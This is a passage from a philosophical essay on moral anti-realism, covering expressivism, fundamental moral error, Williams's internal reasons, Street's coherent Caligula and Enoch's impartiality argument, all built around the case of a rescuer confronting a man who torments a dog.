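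Suikkanen sets out several replies. Michael Ridge pointed out that the argument needs the hidden premise that if you have to believe something to use a sentence sincerely, the sentence is true exactly when that belief is true. This premise is false. To say sincerely that grass is green, you may have to believe that you believe grass is green, but the color of the grass, not your beliefs, makes your sentence true. Smith and Daniel Stoljar added that agreeing to use a sentence when you are in a certain state is different from agreeing to use it to report that state. Dreier's example is the command "Open the door!" You can properly give it only if you are willing to command someone, but nobody could infer from the command itself that you have commanded something. Similarly, we can't infer from "abortion is wrong" that the speaker has at least one moral attitude, although we could if the sentence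 reported one.

Suikkanen accepts these replies but thinks that expressivists are in trouble anyway. His argument does not try to show that "wrong" *means* "disapproved of by me". It aims at a moral conclusion, that all and only the acts I disapprove of are wrong. Applied to the dog, it has three steps:

1. Tormenting the dog is wrong if and only if I can now correctly state that it is wrong.
2. I can correctly state that it is wrong if and only if I can sincerely state it.
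3. I can sincerely state it if and only if I disapprove of tormenting the dog.

So tormenting the dog is wrong if and only if I disapprove of it.

Suikkanen regards the first step as trivial. The third step relies on one view of sincerity, which Gibbard accepts. On Ridge's view, to be sincere I would only have to *believe* that I disapprove, and the conclusion would change accordingly.

Expressivists will object to the second step. Suppose a racist disapproves of equal rights for minorities and calls them morally wrong. Expressivists will say that his statement is sincere but still incorrect, because it is false. Suikkanen replies that if "false" means that the statement fails to match the moral facts, the expressivist has given up her view. And if calling the statement false merely expresses her own support for equal rights, Suikkanen doesn't see how her attitudes could set the standard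 for someone else's statement.

An expressivist can accept the second half of this dilemma without making her attitudes the standard. If someone asks why the racist's statement is incorrect, she will say that skin colour has no bearing on what people are entitled to. She expresses an attitude in giving this reason, but she doesn't cite the attitude as the reason.

The argument also seems to rely on two senses of "correctly". The first step is trivial if a correct statement is a true one. But the second step is plausible for an expressivist only if a correct statement is one that follows the rule for using the word, which is to call something wrong only if you disapprove of it. The first step isn't trivial in that sense. Suppose the rescuer hasn't decided whether it is wrong to eat eggs. She doesn't disapprove of it, so she can't sincerely call it wrong. But she can still think it might be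 wrong, and she would be foolish to conclude that it isn't just because she hasn't made up her mind. Suikkanen concedes in a note that expressivists can use undecided questions like this to resist his conclusion.

To answer Suikkanen fully, the expressivist needs an account on which moral truth requires more than sincerity but doesn't depend on facts that moral judgements represent. If minimalism provides one, expressivism doesn't collapse into subjectivism. If minimalism can't explain how a sincere moral statement can be incorrect, Suikkanen's argument will be much harder to answer.

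### Mistakes that no improvement would correct

The rescuer might also say, "Even my deepest moral view might be mistaken." Blackburn explains such doubts in a passage from *Ruling Passions* that his critics often quote. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. He thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he is an exception. On his account, when the rescuer wonders whether she is wrong to eat meat, she is wondering whether she would change her mind if she knew more or had a better imagination. She can't examine all her views at once, but she can rely on some while she examines others.

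Andy Egan argued in 2007 that this account fails for one kind of mistake. He calls a moral view stable if no change that the person would regard as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge (2015) notes that this definition is ambiguous, because a person's idea of what counts as an improvement can change along the way. He thinks the best reading is that she regards each change as an improvement at the time she makes it. If her view is stable in this sense, she has no rational way to give it up.

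A *fundamental* error, in Egan's sense, is a stable view that is mistaken. His argument then goes like this:

1. Other people can be in fundamental error. Imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who thinks that torture is right, and whom no change that he would welcome could lead to think otherwise.
2. On Blackburn's account, my view is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to abandon it.
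3. If my view is stable, no improvement would lead me to abandon it.
4. So I can't be in fundamental error, and I can know this without examining any of my views.
5. But nobody has a guarantee against a kind of moral error that other people can make.

The last claim contradicts the others. Egan says in the abstract of *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that quasi-realism implies "I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can". Ridge adds that every other quasi-realist could claim the same guarantee for herself, which makes it doubtful that the position is coherent.

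Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan uses "improvement" in two senses. A view is stable if it would survive every change that the person *would regard* as an improvement, but Blackburn thinks that a view is true if it would survive every change that *is* an improvement. On his account, the rescuer's deepest view might be stable and still be mistaken, because she might fail to recognise a real improvement.

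This exposes a slip in Egan's argument, but Sebastian Köhler responded in 2015 that it doesn't meet the challenge. An expressivist has to say what state of mind the rescuer is in when she thinks "my view is stable, but it might be mistaken". For an expressivist, to call a change an improvement is to approve of it. So the rescuer would have to approve of some course of changes that she thinks might lead her to abandon her view, while also thinking that no changes she approved of would do so.

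Blackburn's distinction still explains some cases. The rescuer might admire open-mindedness but suspect that, if someone talked her out of a favourite opinion, she would be too proud to see the change as open-minded. She would then be failing to apply her own standards. But his reply doesn't explain how she could think that the standards themselves might be wrong in a way that nothing she accepted would ever reveal.

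### "Would" and "could"

Ridge tries to describe the state of mind that Köhler asks for. He is extremely confident that if he dropped his pen, it would fall. He also grants that he might drop it and it might not fall, because he hasn't completely ruled out that a fairy would keep it in the air. These thoughts are consistent, since "would" concerns what happens in situations close to the actual one, while "might" covers everything he hasn't completely ruled out.

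In the same way, Ridge can believe that no improvement *would* make him give up his view that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, and still admit that an improvement *could* do so. He can't imagine what evidence would change his mind, but he knows that may only be because his imagination is limited. So a person can consistently think that her view is stable and that it might be mistaken.

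Egan's defenders could strengthen the definition, so that a view counts as "hyper-stable" only if no *possible* series of improvements could overturn it. If Ridge thought that one of his views was hyper-stable, he couldn't also think that it might be mistaken. But he says that anyone certain that her view was hyper-stable would already be smug, whether or not she was an expressivist. Even error theory has clever defenders, so everyone should give it some chance of being right.

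Ridge's solution depends on degrees of confidence in moral claims, which he acknowledges expressivists have trouble explaining. Michael Smith pointed out that how sure people are that something is wrong is different from how wrong they think it is. Someone can be certain that white lies are slightly wrong, but unsure whether abortion is wrong, while thinking that it is very wrong if it is wrong at all. If judging something wrong is just disapproving of it, and disapproval only varies in strength, it's unclear how that strength could represent both confidence and degree of wrongness. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, also takes "I might be mistaken" to express moral uncertainty, and so has to explain that uncertainty in expressivist terms. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, tries instead to develop Blackburn's idea about improvement into a full theory of what makes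 moral judgements correct.

### What the expressivist has to concede

Bex-Priestley, an expressivist himself, thinks that Egan's problem survives Ridge's answer. The rescuer only has to admit that one of her views might be stable without her knowing it. According to Bex-Priestley, she then has to accept that if that view is stable, it is true. To deny this she would have to think it possible that the view is stable and false, and he argues that this thought is inconsistent for an expressivist in just the way Köhler described. No realist would accept that a stable view has to be true.

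Ridge considers a similar move. He says that if he imagines becoming so dogmatic that nothing could change his mind, he can judge that imaginary self mistaken by his actual standards. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Bex-Priestley, who is asking about the views and standards a person already has.

Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realism, as Blackburn first described it, fails, because there is something realists can say about right and wrong that expressivists can't. He welcomes this, since it also gives him an answer to creeping minimalism. It leaves expressivists with three options:

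- They can deny that a stable Caligula is possible, and hope that everyone who kept improving would end up agreeing.
- They can say that a stable Caligula isn't mistaken, because his moral truth is different from ours.
- They can say that he is mistaken and that they couldn't be mistaken in the same way.

Bex-Priestley takes the last option, which he thinks is less arrogant than it sounds. The word "fundamental" is misleading here, because he can still doubt any of his views about fundamental matters. He only has to believe that wherever he is wrong, he could in principle come to see it. He believes the same of everyone he has met, though in their case he had to learn this from experience.

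Lenman comes closer to saying that Caligula's truth is different. He treats smugness as a vice in people arguing with one another, the opposite of having no confidence in one's convictions. They avoid it if they don't demand more humility from others than they show themselves, which an expressivist can easily do. Lenman doubts that human beings often disagree fundamentally, since even bitter opponents share a great deal. He then imagines the Others, clever creatures on a distant planet whose morality we would find horrible and whom none of our arguments could persuade. He doesn't want to call them wrong: "Not really, they are just very different." Their conduct might horrify us as cancer and earthquakes do, but he sees no use in criticizing it morally.

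Lenman's account of smugness is attractive, but his treatment of the Others gives up a lot. If they tormented animals for fun, the rescuer would want to say that this was wrong, even if telling them so was pointless. Expressivism allows her to say it, because her disapproval can extend to other planets as easily as to imaginary towns. Bex-Priestley's option lets her keep that judgement, but she has to accept a guarantee about herself that she can't extend to others.

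So an expressivist can sincerely say "even my deepest moral view might be mistaken", provided that she can explain moral uncertainty. But she apparently can't say that her view might be mistaken in a way that no improvement she accepted could correct. Whether this matters depends partly on whether ordinary people ever have that thought. Egan believes that refusing to exempt ourselves from this kind of error is important to how we think about morality, while Bex-Priestley answers that most people have never considered the question in these terms. Lenman notes that many people in history were unshakeably confident of moral beliefs that he now rejects, and many of us wonder whether we are as blind as they were. But a slave owner who had listened to his slaves might have changed his mind and been glad of it, so the rescuer can fear being like him just by fearing that she hasn't listened well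 enough.

Realists can make sense of the more extreme fear, but they have to say why they should trust their own moral sense over Caligula's. Bex-Priestley thinks that expressivists have an advantage because they can't coherently think of themselves as cut off from the moral truth. A sceptic will reply that being unable to doubt something is not evidence that it is true, since an expressivist Caligula couldn't coherently think of himself as cut off from the moral truth either.

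## What each view can say to someone who does not care

The man with the dog might be as untroubled by doubt as Caligula. Suppose he knows exactly how much the dog is suffering, has thought hard about what he values, and finds nothing there that counts against what he is doing. The rescuer has tried every kind of persuasion open to a preference-based anti-realist, and he has shrugged. Four questions about him are easy to confuse:

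1. Is he doing something wrong?
2. Does he have a reason to stop?
3. Is he irrational?
4. Will anything she says change what he does?

We can ask whether someone who does not care acts wrongly, whether he has a reason to stop, whether he is irrational if he continues, and whether our words will stop him, and the answers can differ. Foot thinks that such a person acts wrongly and may still have no reason to stop. A woman asleep in a burning house has a reason to get out, but she isn't irrational for staying in bed. A stirring speech can change what someone does without giving him a reason to do it. Someone who tells him "you have a reason to stop, whatever you want" answers only the question about reasons, though she may hope that saying it will also make him stop.

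### Williams on internal and external reasons

The best-known argument that this man has no reason to stop is in Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). Williams distinguishes two interpretations of the sentence "he has a reason to do it". On the internal interpretation, the sentence is true only if doing it would serve one of his motives, while on the external interpretation, it can be true whatever his motives are.

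Williams takes his example of an external claim from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family could know this and still insist that there was a reason for him to join.

A person may have more internal reasons than he realises. Williams counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, along with desires, and none of these has to be selfish. People can also be wrong about their reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol that he mistakes for gin. Deliberation can uncover new reasons, for instance when a person vividly imagines an outcome and finds that he wants it, or no longer wants it. Williams thinks there is no sharp boundary between rational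 thought and inspiration or conversion, so the rescuer should be slow to conclude that the torturer has no reason to stop. But Williams accepts that people sometimes lack reasons we would expect them to have. If a sick man has no interest in his health, and no amount of sound deliberation would give him one, he has no internal reason to take his medicine.

Williams's argument against external reasons goes roughly like this:

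1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. An external reason can't explain an action by itself, because it holds even when the person has no motive to act. His *belief* that he has the reason might explain the action.
3. But someone who believes this already has a motive, and so has an internal reason. To find a purely external reason, we have to consider a person who lacks the motive and then comes to believe that he has the reason.
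4. It matters how he comes to believe it. Owen's family might win him over with moving rhetoric, but that wouldn't show that they were right. He has to acquire the new motive by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead from these to the new motive, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has no rational way to reach the new motive.

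Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if the person acted. He starts from the idea that you have a reason only if you can act for it. According to Robertson, in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, this idea also appeals to many Kantians and Aristotelians who, unlike Williams, believe in external reasons.

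### The cruel husband

Williams's most discussed example is a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. As Brunero describes the case in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, sound deliberation from the husband's motives could not lead him to be nicer to her. Williams accepts that he therefore has no reason to be nicer.

In a later paper, *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, Williams allows that we can still call such a man selfish and brutal, among other things. We can also say that his wife's life would be much better if he changed. But Williams thinks that people who insist on adding "and you have a reason to change" usually want to accuse the man of irrationality. He calls this accusation "bluff" once they have admitted that nothing in the man's motives supports it.

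Williams thinks that someone who says "you have a reason" is often making a hopeful claim about the listener's internal reasons, on the assumption that the listener must care at some level. The rescuer can honestly make this claim to the torturer when she first meets him. Williams's charge of bluffing applies if she keeps telling him he has a reason after becoming convinced that he doesn't care at any level.

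T. M. Scanlon disputes the charge. He thinks that people are irrational, strictly speaking, when they fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be a reason. The husband doesn't judge his wife's feelings to be a reason for anything, so someone can say that he has a reason to be nicer without calling him irrational. Williams later conceded that his opponents could say this. Much of the bluff then disappears, because a speaker who never called the man irrational isn't pretending to be able to prove that he is.

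Scanlon also argues from the criticisms that Williams allows, such as calling the husband inconsiderate. This implies that he gives too little weight to his wife's feelings, and Scanlon asks how that could be a failing in him if her feelings were not reasons for him. Williams can answer that it is a failing by our standards and a disaster for his wife, but that it needn't be a failure to recognise his own reasons. A man with no ear for music is missing something, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to go to concerts. This answer is consistent, but "inconsiderate" then describes only how the husband differs from decent people, when most of us would also mean that he is getting something wrong.

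Derek Parfit's objection is more general. He thinks that reasons come from facts about what we might do, not from our desires. In an example Kantymir reports, the fact that smoking is likely to shorten our lives gives us a reason not to smoke even if we don't care about living long. Parfit compares ignoring such a fact to ignoring a cry for help, since the cry is there whether or not anyone responds. The comparison explains his view, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that facts can be reasons in this way.

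Brunero reports another objection from Parfit, that on a view like Williams's, a person's reasons always rest in the end on a desire that nothing gives him a reason to have. This objection applies to the rescuer's own reasons as well as to her argument with the torturer. She has a reason to pull him off the dog because she wants the dog to stop suffering, but apparently she has no reason to want that. Alan Goldman, who defends a view like Williams's, replies that our deepest concerns need no reasons, and that it would be worse than odd to cite reasons for loving one's own children. Brunero answers that a parent may not need to hear a reason even if there is one. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that such a reason exists.

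### Whether deliberation has to start from existing motives

Critics often say that Williams assumes what he needs to prove. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay 2009) traces this complaint through the literature. Nearly everyone agrees that a fully rational person would respond to his reasons. But a believer in external reasons will say that such a person cares about other creatures' pain, so the torturer, who doesn't care, isn't fully rational. Williams rules this out only by treating rationality as reasoning well from whatever motives one has. John McDowell suggests that coming to see things correctly might be more like a conversion than like following an argument.

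On McDowell's suggestion, the cruel husband has a reason to change because he would be moved to if he saw things as a virtuous person does. But "deliberating correctly" then includes caring about the right things. The torturer could agree that he doesn't deliberate correctly in that sense and learn only that he isn't virtuous, which the rescuer had already told him.

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, replies more ambitiously that if reason alone can motivate people, then everyone already has something in them that moral reasons could move. Finlay notes that Williams later said he had no basic disagreement with her paper. A Kantian can therefore accept Williams's condition and still hold that every torturer has a reason to stop, provided that reasoning well would eventually lead every torturer to care. Williams sees no grounds for expecting that. They disagree about whether reasoning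 can lead someone who starts with no concern for others to care about them, and Williams's argument doesn't settle this.

Finlay thinks that the usual version of the argument is so weak that Williams can't have meant it. He reads Williams as starting from an account of what a reason is. On this account, if you believe that the dog's pain is a reason for you to stop, you believe that it explains why you *would* stop if you reasoned validly and imaginatively from true beliefs. If "reason" means this, Williams doesn't need a theory of ideal rationality. But Parfit can reply that by "reason" he means a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and that the dog's pain counts in favour of stopping however the torturer would deliberate.

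Some philosophers instead reject Williams's premise that a person has a reason only if he could act for it. Brunero retells Mark Schroeder's example of Nate, who loves surprise parties but hates them when they go wrong. Nate's friends are hiding in the living room to surprise him, which seems to be a reason for him to go in. Yet he can't go in *for* this reason, since finding out about the party would spoil it. Hille Paakkunainen replies that if this were a reason, Nate could do what he ought to do only by accident, however wise and well informed he was, which is hard to believe. It might be good for Nate to go in without his having a reason to. Even if he does have a reason, it depends on his love of surprise parties, so the example can damage Williams's argument without showing that anyone has a reason unconnected with what he wants.

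### Reasoning with someone and working on him

Kate Manne reaches a conclusion like Williams's by starting from what people do when they reason together. As Brunero explains her argument, Manne takes a person's reasons to be the considerations that the best possible adviser, someone wise, fully informed and on that person's side, would offer when reasoning with them. Such an adviser would treat the torturer as entitled to make up his own mind, not as an obstacle to get around. If she knew that he would never accept a consideration, however long they talked, pressing it on him would no longer be reasoning with him. So if the torturer would never accept the dog's pain as a reason, it isn't a reason for him.

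One could reply that a claim can be true even when there's no point in making it. For example, an adviser might not mention the dog's pain because she knows it won't interest the torturer. Manne thinks this reply is irrelevant, because she doesn't believe that something can be a person's reason if there would never be any point in offering it to him.

Brunero therefore argues against Manne by pointing to other ways we think about reasons. Someone brainwashed by propaganda may be unmoved by evidence even when an ideal adviser presents it, but the evidence still gives her a reason to change her mind. We also reason *about* people, not only with them. Two friends might list the pros and cons of a third friend's going to a certain university without asking which of them would impress him. The items on their list seem to be reasons for him to go or not to go. Similarly, two bystanders discussing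 what the torturer ought to do would include the dog's agony on their list even though he doesn't care about it. This seems to be a good objection, though Williams could say that the bystanders are listing what would make the outcome better or worse, not the torturer's reasons.

Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, offers a counterexample to Manne's view. A lonely woman finds social contact so exhausting that one conversation leaves her unable to face another for weeks. She has an excellent reason to phone an old friend, but if she first talked it over with an ideal adviser, she would no longer want to phone anybody. Hyun concludes that Manne's view is false, and that we can still believe that a husband who beats his wife has every reason to treat her better. The example shows that Manne's test gives the wrong answer when the conversation itself destroys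 the motive, but the husband had no such motive to begin with, so we still need another argument that he has a reason to change.

Manne's position also shows that someone can accept Williams's conclusion about reasons without being an anti-realist about value. In *Not by Reasons Alone*, Manne (2011) bases reasons on objective values and holds that desires can only rule reasons out. On this view, the dog's suffering could be objectively bad and would give most people a reason to prevent it, but the torturer would have no such reason because he does not care at all. A realist who held this view could offer him no more reasons than Foot can.

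### Street and the ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard invented a character, the ideally coherent Caligula, to test views that derive reasons from a person's own values. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, none of his values conflict, and further reflection would not change them. Since Sharon Street thinks what a person ought to do follows from his own values, she has to say Caligula has most reason to torture people. Many philosophers think this implication is enough to refute her view.

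Street accepts the result. She agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the standpoint of someone who already values things. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to valuing humanity, but Street thinks that merely valuing something commits a person to almost no particular values. His reasons depend on the values he happens to start with, which could have been different.

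Street also thinks that our imagination misleads us about this case. When we hear "Caligula", we picture a man like the real emperor, who presumably wanted admiration, feared assassins and was fond of somebody. A man like that very probably has reasons to stop torturing people, whether or not he notices them. To imagine the ideally coherent Caligula, we have to remove everything in him that might give him a reason to stop, which leaves a creature more alien than any tyrant in history. Street finds it much less obvious that such a creature is making a mistake about its own reasons.

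This explains well why we are so sure that actual torturers have reasons to stop. It is less comforting about an alien torturer's victims, who suffer just as much. Street can say that *we* have every reason to stop him, because our values condemn what he does. But she can't say that he has overlooked a reason of his own, which is usually what people who find her view intolerable want to say.

### Future Tuesdays, and eating a car

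Realists have also looked for cases in which a person harms only himself, where moral disagreement doesn't affect our judgement. If the person in even one such case had a reason that didn't depend on what he wanted, that would show that reasons don't have to depend on wants.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on a Tuesday until that day arrives. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thinks the man's preference is plainly irrational.

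Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, she distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday bitterly regretting his choice. Street points out that he is then in effect at war with himself, since on other days he has to plot to make sure he goes through with the operation on Tuesday. This is bizarre, but the conflict between what he wants at different times explains why. In the second, he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is having it, much like patients on morphine who say that their pain no longer bothers them. It is then unclear why he should avoid it.

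Chappell argues for a third interpretation. To challenge Street, a realist needs an example of a man who suffers on Tuesday as badly as anyone would, yet on reflection never thinks his suffering counted against choosing Tuesday. Such a man may be conceivable, and many people will feel that he is missing something. But Street can ask whether they are really imagining him or an ordinary person who screams on the operating table and wishes he had chosen Wednesday.

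In 2025, contributors to an online forum argued over some simpler cases. One man wants to eat a car, although he knows he won't enjoy it and it will hurt. Another person wants so badly to be thin that she starves to death, giving up a happy life. A four-year-old is willing to suffer great agony later to have a triangular cookie. If all reasons depend on what people want, then none of them seems to have any reason to do otherwise, as long as they are well informed.

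Preference-based anti-realists such as Williams and Street can agree that anyone like this whom we are likely to meet has strong reasons to choose differently. A person starving herself usually wants other things, such as to stay alive and to see her friends, and she may have false beliefs about how she looks. The child can't imagine the agony, and will want it to stop as soon as it starts. Some anti-realists add that the man who eats the car is irrational because he is acting against his own desire not to suffer. That would be true of nearly anyone who tried it, but it changes the example, in which his wish is supposed to survive full information and reflection.

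A preference-based anti-realist has to accept that someone with no competing desires has no reason to leave the car alone. This counts against the view, but it is hard to say how much, because we have no experience of people like this. Our confidence that they are being foolish comes from people who would be sorry afterwards. Even so, it is strange to think that anybody could sensibly choose a lifetime of pain for the sake of a triangular cookie.

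Expressivists don't have to accept this conclusion. On a view like Gibbard's, the rescuer can consider what to do if she had the car-eater's desires, and plan not to eat the car even then. When she says that he has a reason to stop, she expresses that plan. She can also call him irrational, though he may not care. So these cases count against theories that derive reasons from desires, not against anti-realism in general.

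### Condemning someone without calling him irrational

Preference-based anti-realists can still oppose the torturer for reasons of their own. The rescuer can take the dog away without first finding a flaw in his thinking, just as she could take it from a wolf. She can also call him cruel, warn other people about him and ask the police to arrest him. Williams observes that the trouble with a selfish person "is not characteristically irrationality". Most people who think about the man with the dog would agree that poor reasoning is not his worst fault. An error theorist can do most of this too, but she would have to use "cruel" without the moral part of its meaning.

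Blame is more difficult. Brunero describes a doctor who prescribes a drug knowing that it will cause a serious allergic reaction in the patient. Withholding the drug would serve none of the doctor's desires, but we still blame the doctor, and not caring is no excuse. Williams thought that ordinary blame assumes the person had a reason to act differently, and that it doesn't apply to some of the most monstrous acts. If he is right about both blame and reasons, we can loathe the torturer, but we can't blame him as we would blame a man who loved dogs and gave in to his friends. That seems backwards, since the torturer's indifference makes him worse. Someone who accepts Williams's view of reasons could avoid this result by denying that blame assumes the person had such a reason.

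### Whether realism does better

A non-naturalist realist can tell the torturer that he is doing wrong and has a reason to stop, and mean both as observer-independent truths. If she agrees with Scanlon, she needn't add that he is irrational. Realism therefore lets her say something that preference-based anti-realists cannot. But the torturer may still reply that he sees no such reason, or that he believes her and doesn't care. A person who badly wants to do what is right might stop on hearing her, but he already has a motive she can appeal to, so he has an internal reason as well.

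Owen Wingrave's family could also say, with complete conviction, that he had a reason to join the army, whatever he wanted. If external reasons exist, the Wingraves were probably wrong and the rescuer is right, but "you have a reason, whatever you want" would sound the same to Owen as to the torturer. To distinguish the two cases, a realist has to talk about armies, family pride and pain, as an anti-realist would.

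A realist can reply that whether something is justified doesn't depend on whether it persuades anyone. A proof in geometry is sound even if a student refuses to follow it, and a threat can be very effective without justifying anything. The complaint that moral facts wouldn't make the torturer stop is about what would change his behaviour, while the realist's claim is about whether he has a reason to stop.

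This reply is correct, and Williams could accept it. He thinks that a reason must be able to move a person *if he deliberates soundly*, not that a person's reasons are whatever happens to move him. That is why he discounts the rhetoric of Owen's family. The torturer might have an internal reason to stop but be too drunk to see it. The rescuer could then justify her demand to him even if the justification had no effect on him.

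The comparison with geometry is less helpful when it comes to action. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, remarks that conclusions about what we should do ideally lead to action, unlike conclusions in science. If a student accepts a theorem and never acts on it, nothing has gone wrong. It is much stranger if the torturer accepts that he has overwhelming reason to stop but calmly carries on. A realist can say that he is weak-willed or, in Scanlon's strict sense, irrational, since he is ignoring what he judges to be a reason. But she can say this only because he has agreed with her. If he never agrees, she can't use the claim that he has reason to stop to persuade him, even if it is true.

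The rescuer may still have good reason to say it, because people justify their actions to others as well as to the person they oppose. A judge explains a sentence in open court even when the prisoner is certain to reject the explanation, because the victim and the public also want to know why he is going to prison. The rescuer might tell a bystander that the man had every reason to stop, and a realist and an expressivist can both say this and mean it. If Williams is right, she should instead say that the man was cruel, that the dog was in agony, and that this was reason enough for *her* to intervene. The bystander will probably accept that.

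## Whether moral persuasion without objective facts is unfair pressure

If the rescuer says only that the dog's agony is reason enough for *her* to intervene, the torturer may ask why she should get her way, since people who want different things usually compromise. Enoch turned this thought into an argument against anti-realism in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and later developed it in *Taking Morality Seriously*. He argues that if anti-realists were right about the nature of morality, the rescuer would be wrong to insist.

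### The argument from impartiality

Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other see a film. They could toss a coin, or see the film today and play tennis next week. Enoch thinks it would be wrong for either of them to simply insist, because they would be treating their own preference as more important just because it is theirs.

Disagreements about facts are different. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, give the example of two people defusing a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, while the other wants to cut the blue one, which would set the bomb off. The person who is right has no duty to toss a coin to decide which wire to cut.

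Enoch thinks that moral conflicts are more like the argument about the wires. In his own example, two people are planning an experiment, and one of them favours a method that is slightly cheaper but causes animals serious pain. He starts by supposing that a crude kind of subjectivism is true, and then derives a contradiction:

1. Moral judgements only report preferences, on a par with preferring tennis to a film.
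2. If so, moral conflicts are just conflicts of preference.
3. In a conflict of preference, people should look for an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
4. So it is wrong to stand one's ground in a moral conflict.
5. But in some moral conflicts it is permissible, and perhaps required, to stand one's ground.

Enoch concludes that crude subjectivism is false. The rescuer shouldn't toss a coin to decide what happens to the dog, or let the man torture this dog on condition that she can look after the next one.

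He allows that people sometimes, and perhaps even usually, needn't compromise over preferences, and that he can't say exactly where the duty to compromise begins and ends. He also allows that people should sometimes compromise over facts, because the other person is just as likely to be right or because insisting would do too much damage. So he asks us to set these complications aside and imagine someone who is right, has better grounds than her opponent, and can insist without causing a disaster. His argument requires only that in some moral conflicts she may insist, even though she would have to compromise if the conflict were just about preferences.

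Nobody holds the crude view, so Enoch tries to extend the argument. A more sophisticated anti-realist might say that moral attitudes are special because we may stand by them in a way we may not stand by a taste for tennis. Enoch asks what makes them special. An anti-realist who can answer only that we may stand by them has assumed the difference he was supposed to explain. A realist can say that moral disputes, like disputes about wires, have a right answer. Enoch exempts theories like Korsgaard's, which base morality on attitudes that every agent must have, because they don't treat moral attitudes as one person's preferences against another's.

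Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, attributes two arguments against expressivists to Enoch. The first is that they turn moral conflicts into conflicts of preference. The second is that they must think our feelings ultimately explain why moral claims are true, and nobody's feelings count for more than anyone else's. Sinclair answers the second with Blackburn's reply that an expressivist can deny that morality depends on our feelings, and Sepielli also thinks the argument fails against expressivists. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, complains that Enoch does little more than insist that quasi-realists can't do what they say they can. That seems fair, because the argument about explanation will convince only people who already think that expressivism makes morality depend on us.

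Error theorists can ignore the argument because, as Faraci points out, it relies on the moral premise that the rescuer may stand her ground, and they don't accept moral premises. *Robust realism* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, adds that a determined anti-realist could give up the same premise and conclude that people should compromise more. She would then have to toss the coin for the dog, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory about the nature of morality.

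### Watches, stars and shrimps

In *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, Manne and Sobel doubt that preferences and facts differ in the way Enoch's argument requires. If you own two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. If I want more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent between the two skies.

Enoch could answer that people need to compromise only when they have to act together. But then the need to act together may be what calls for compromise, and it does so in moral disputes too. Manne and Sobel imagine two people who can save a child only if they agree on a plan. Each thinks the other's plan would work but would be slightly worse morally, and neither has persuaded the other. They should obviously toss a coin. Enoch prefers to answer that there is always some pressure to compromise over preferences, which other considerations often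 outweigh, but the example of the stars makes this hard to believe.

Manne and Sobel suggest that we may stand our ground when it is important that we get our way, whatever the dispute is about. They test this by comparing moral disagreements with equally important non-moral ones. Suppose the two friends are going to volunteer, and one thinks it morally better to help a film society while the other thinks it morally better to teach tennis to troubled teenagers. Neither should insist, even though their disagreement is now a moral one. Or suppose Jack wants to add shrimp to the meals he shares with Jill. She may refuse whether she thinks eating shrimp is wrong or just finds it disgusting, because being able to refuse a food matters more than being able to eat everything one likes.

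In their most telling case, a man agrees that torturing a dog is wrong and wants to spend the afternoon doing it for that very reason. He and the rescuer have no moral disagreement, only conflicting preferences, but she should still refuse to compromise. Enoch could reply that the wrongness of the act is a fact whether or not anyone disputes it, and that this fact entitles her to insist. But the importance of the dog's pain explains her entitlement just as well.

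Enoch offers his own example, which he thinks importance can't explain. The only two doctors in a town are grieving and would rather not work. Staying off work matters a great deal to each of them, yet they ought to share the shifts. Manne and Sobel answer that it matters even more that patients have a doctor. If the two were hospital clowns, whose work matters less, perhaps both could stay at home.

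But it can't be enough that something is important to the person insisting, because torturing dogs might be the most important thing in the man's life. The rescuer has to say that the dog's pain is important in a way that the man's hobby isn't. Manne and Sobel leave open whether every anti-realist can say this. A simple subjectivist may not be able to, while an expressivist can say it in the same way she says the act is wrong.

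### What it takes to be impartial

Other critics accept that the rescuer should be impartial and argue that she is. Sepielli points out that the dog is a third party to the dispute. The man wants to be amused, while the rescuer wants to protect the dog and the dog has a strong interest in not being hurt. Anybody who weighed all of these fairly would side with the rescuer. Enoch might reply that the dog isn't a party to the dispute, but Sepielli doubts that being a party matters. If two colleagues are choosing a restaurant and one passes out in the back of the car, his preferences still count.

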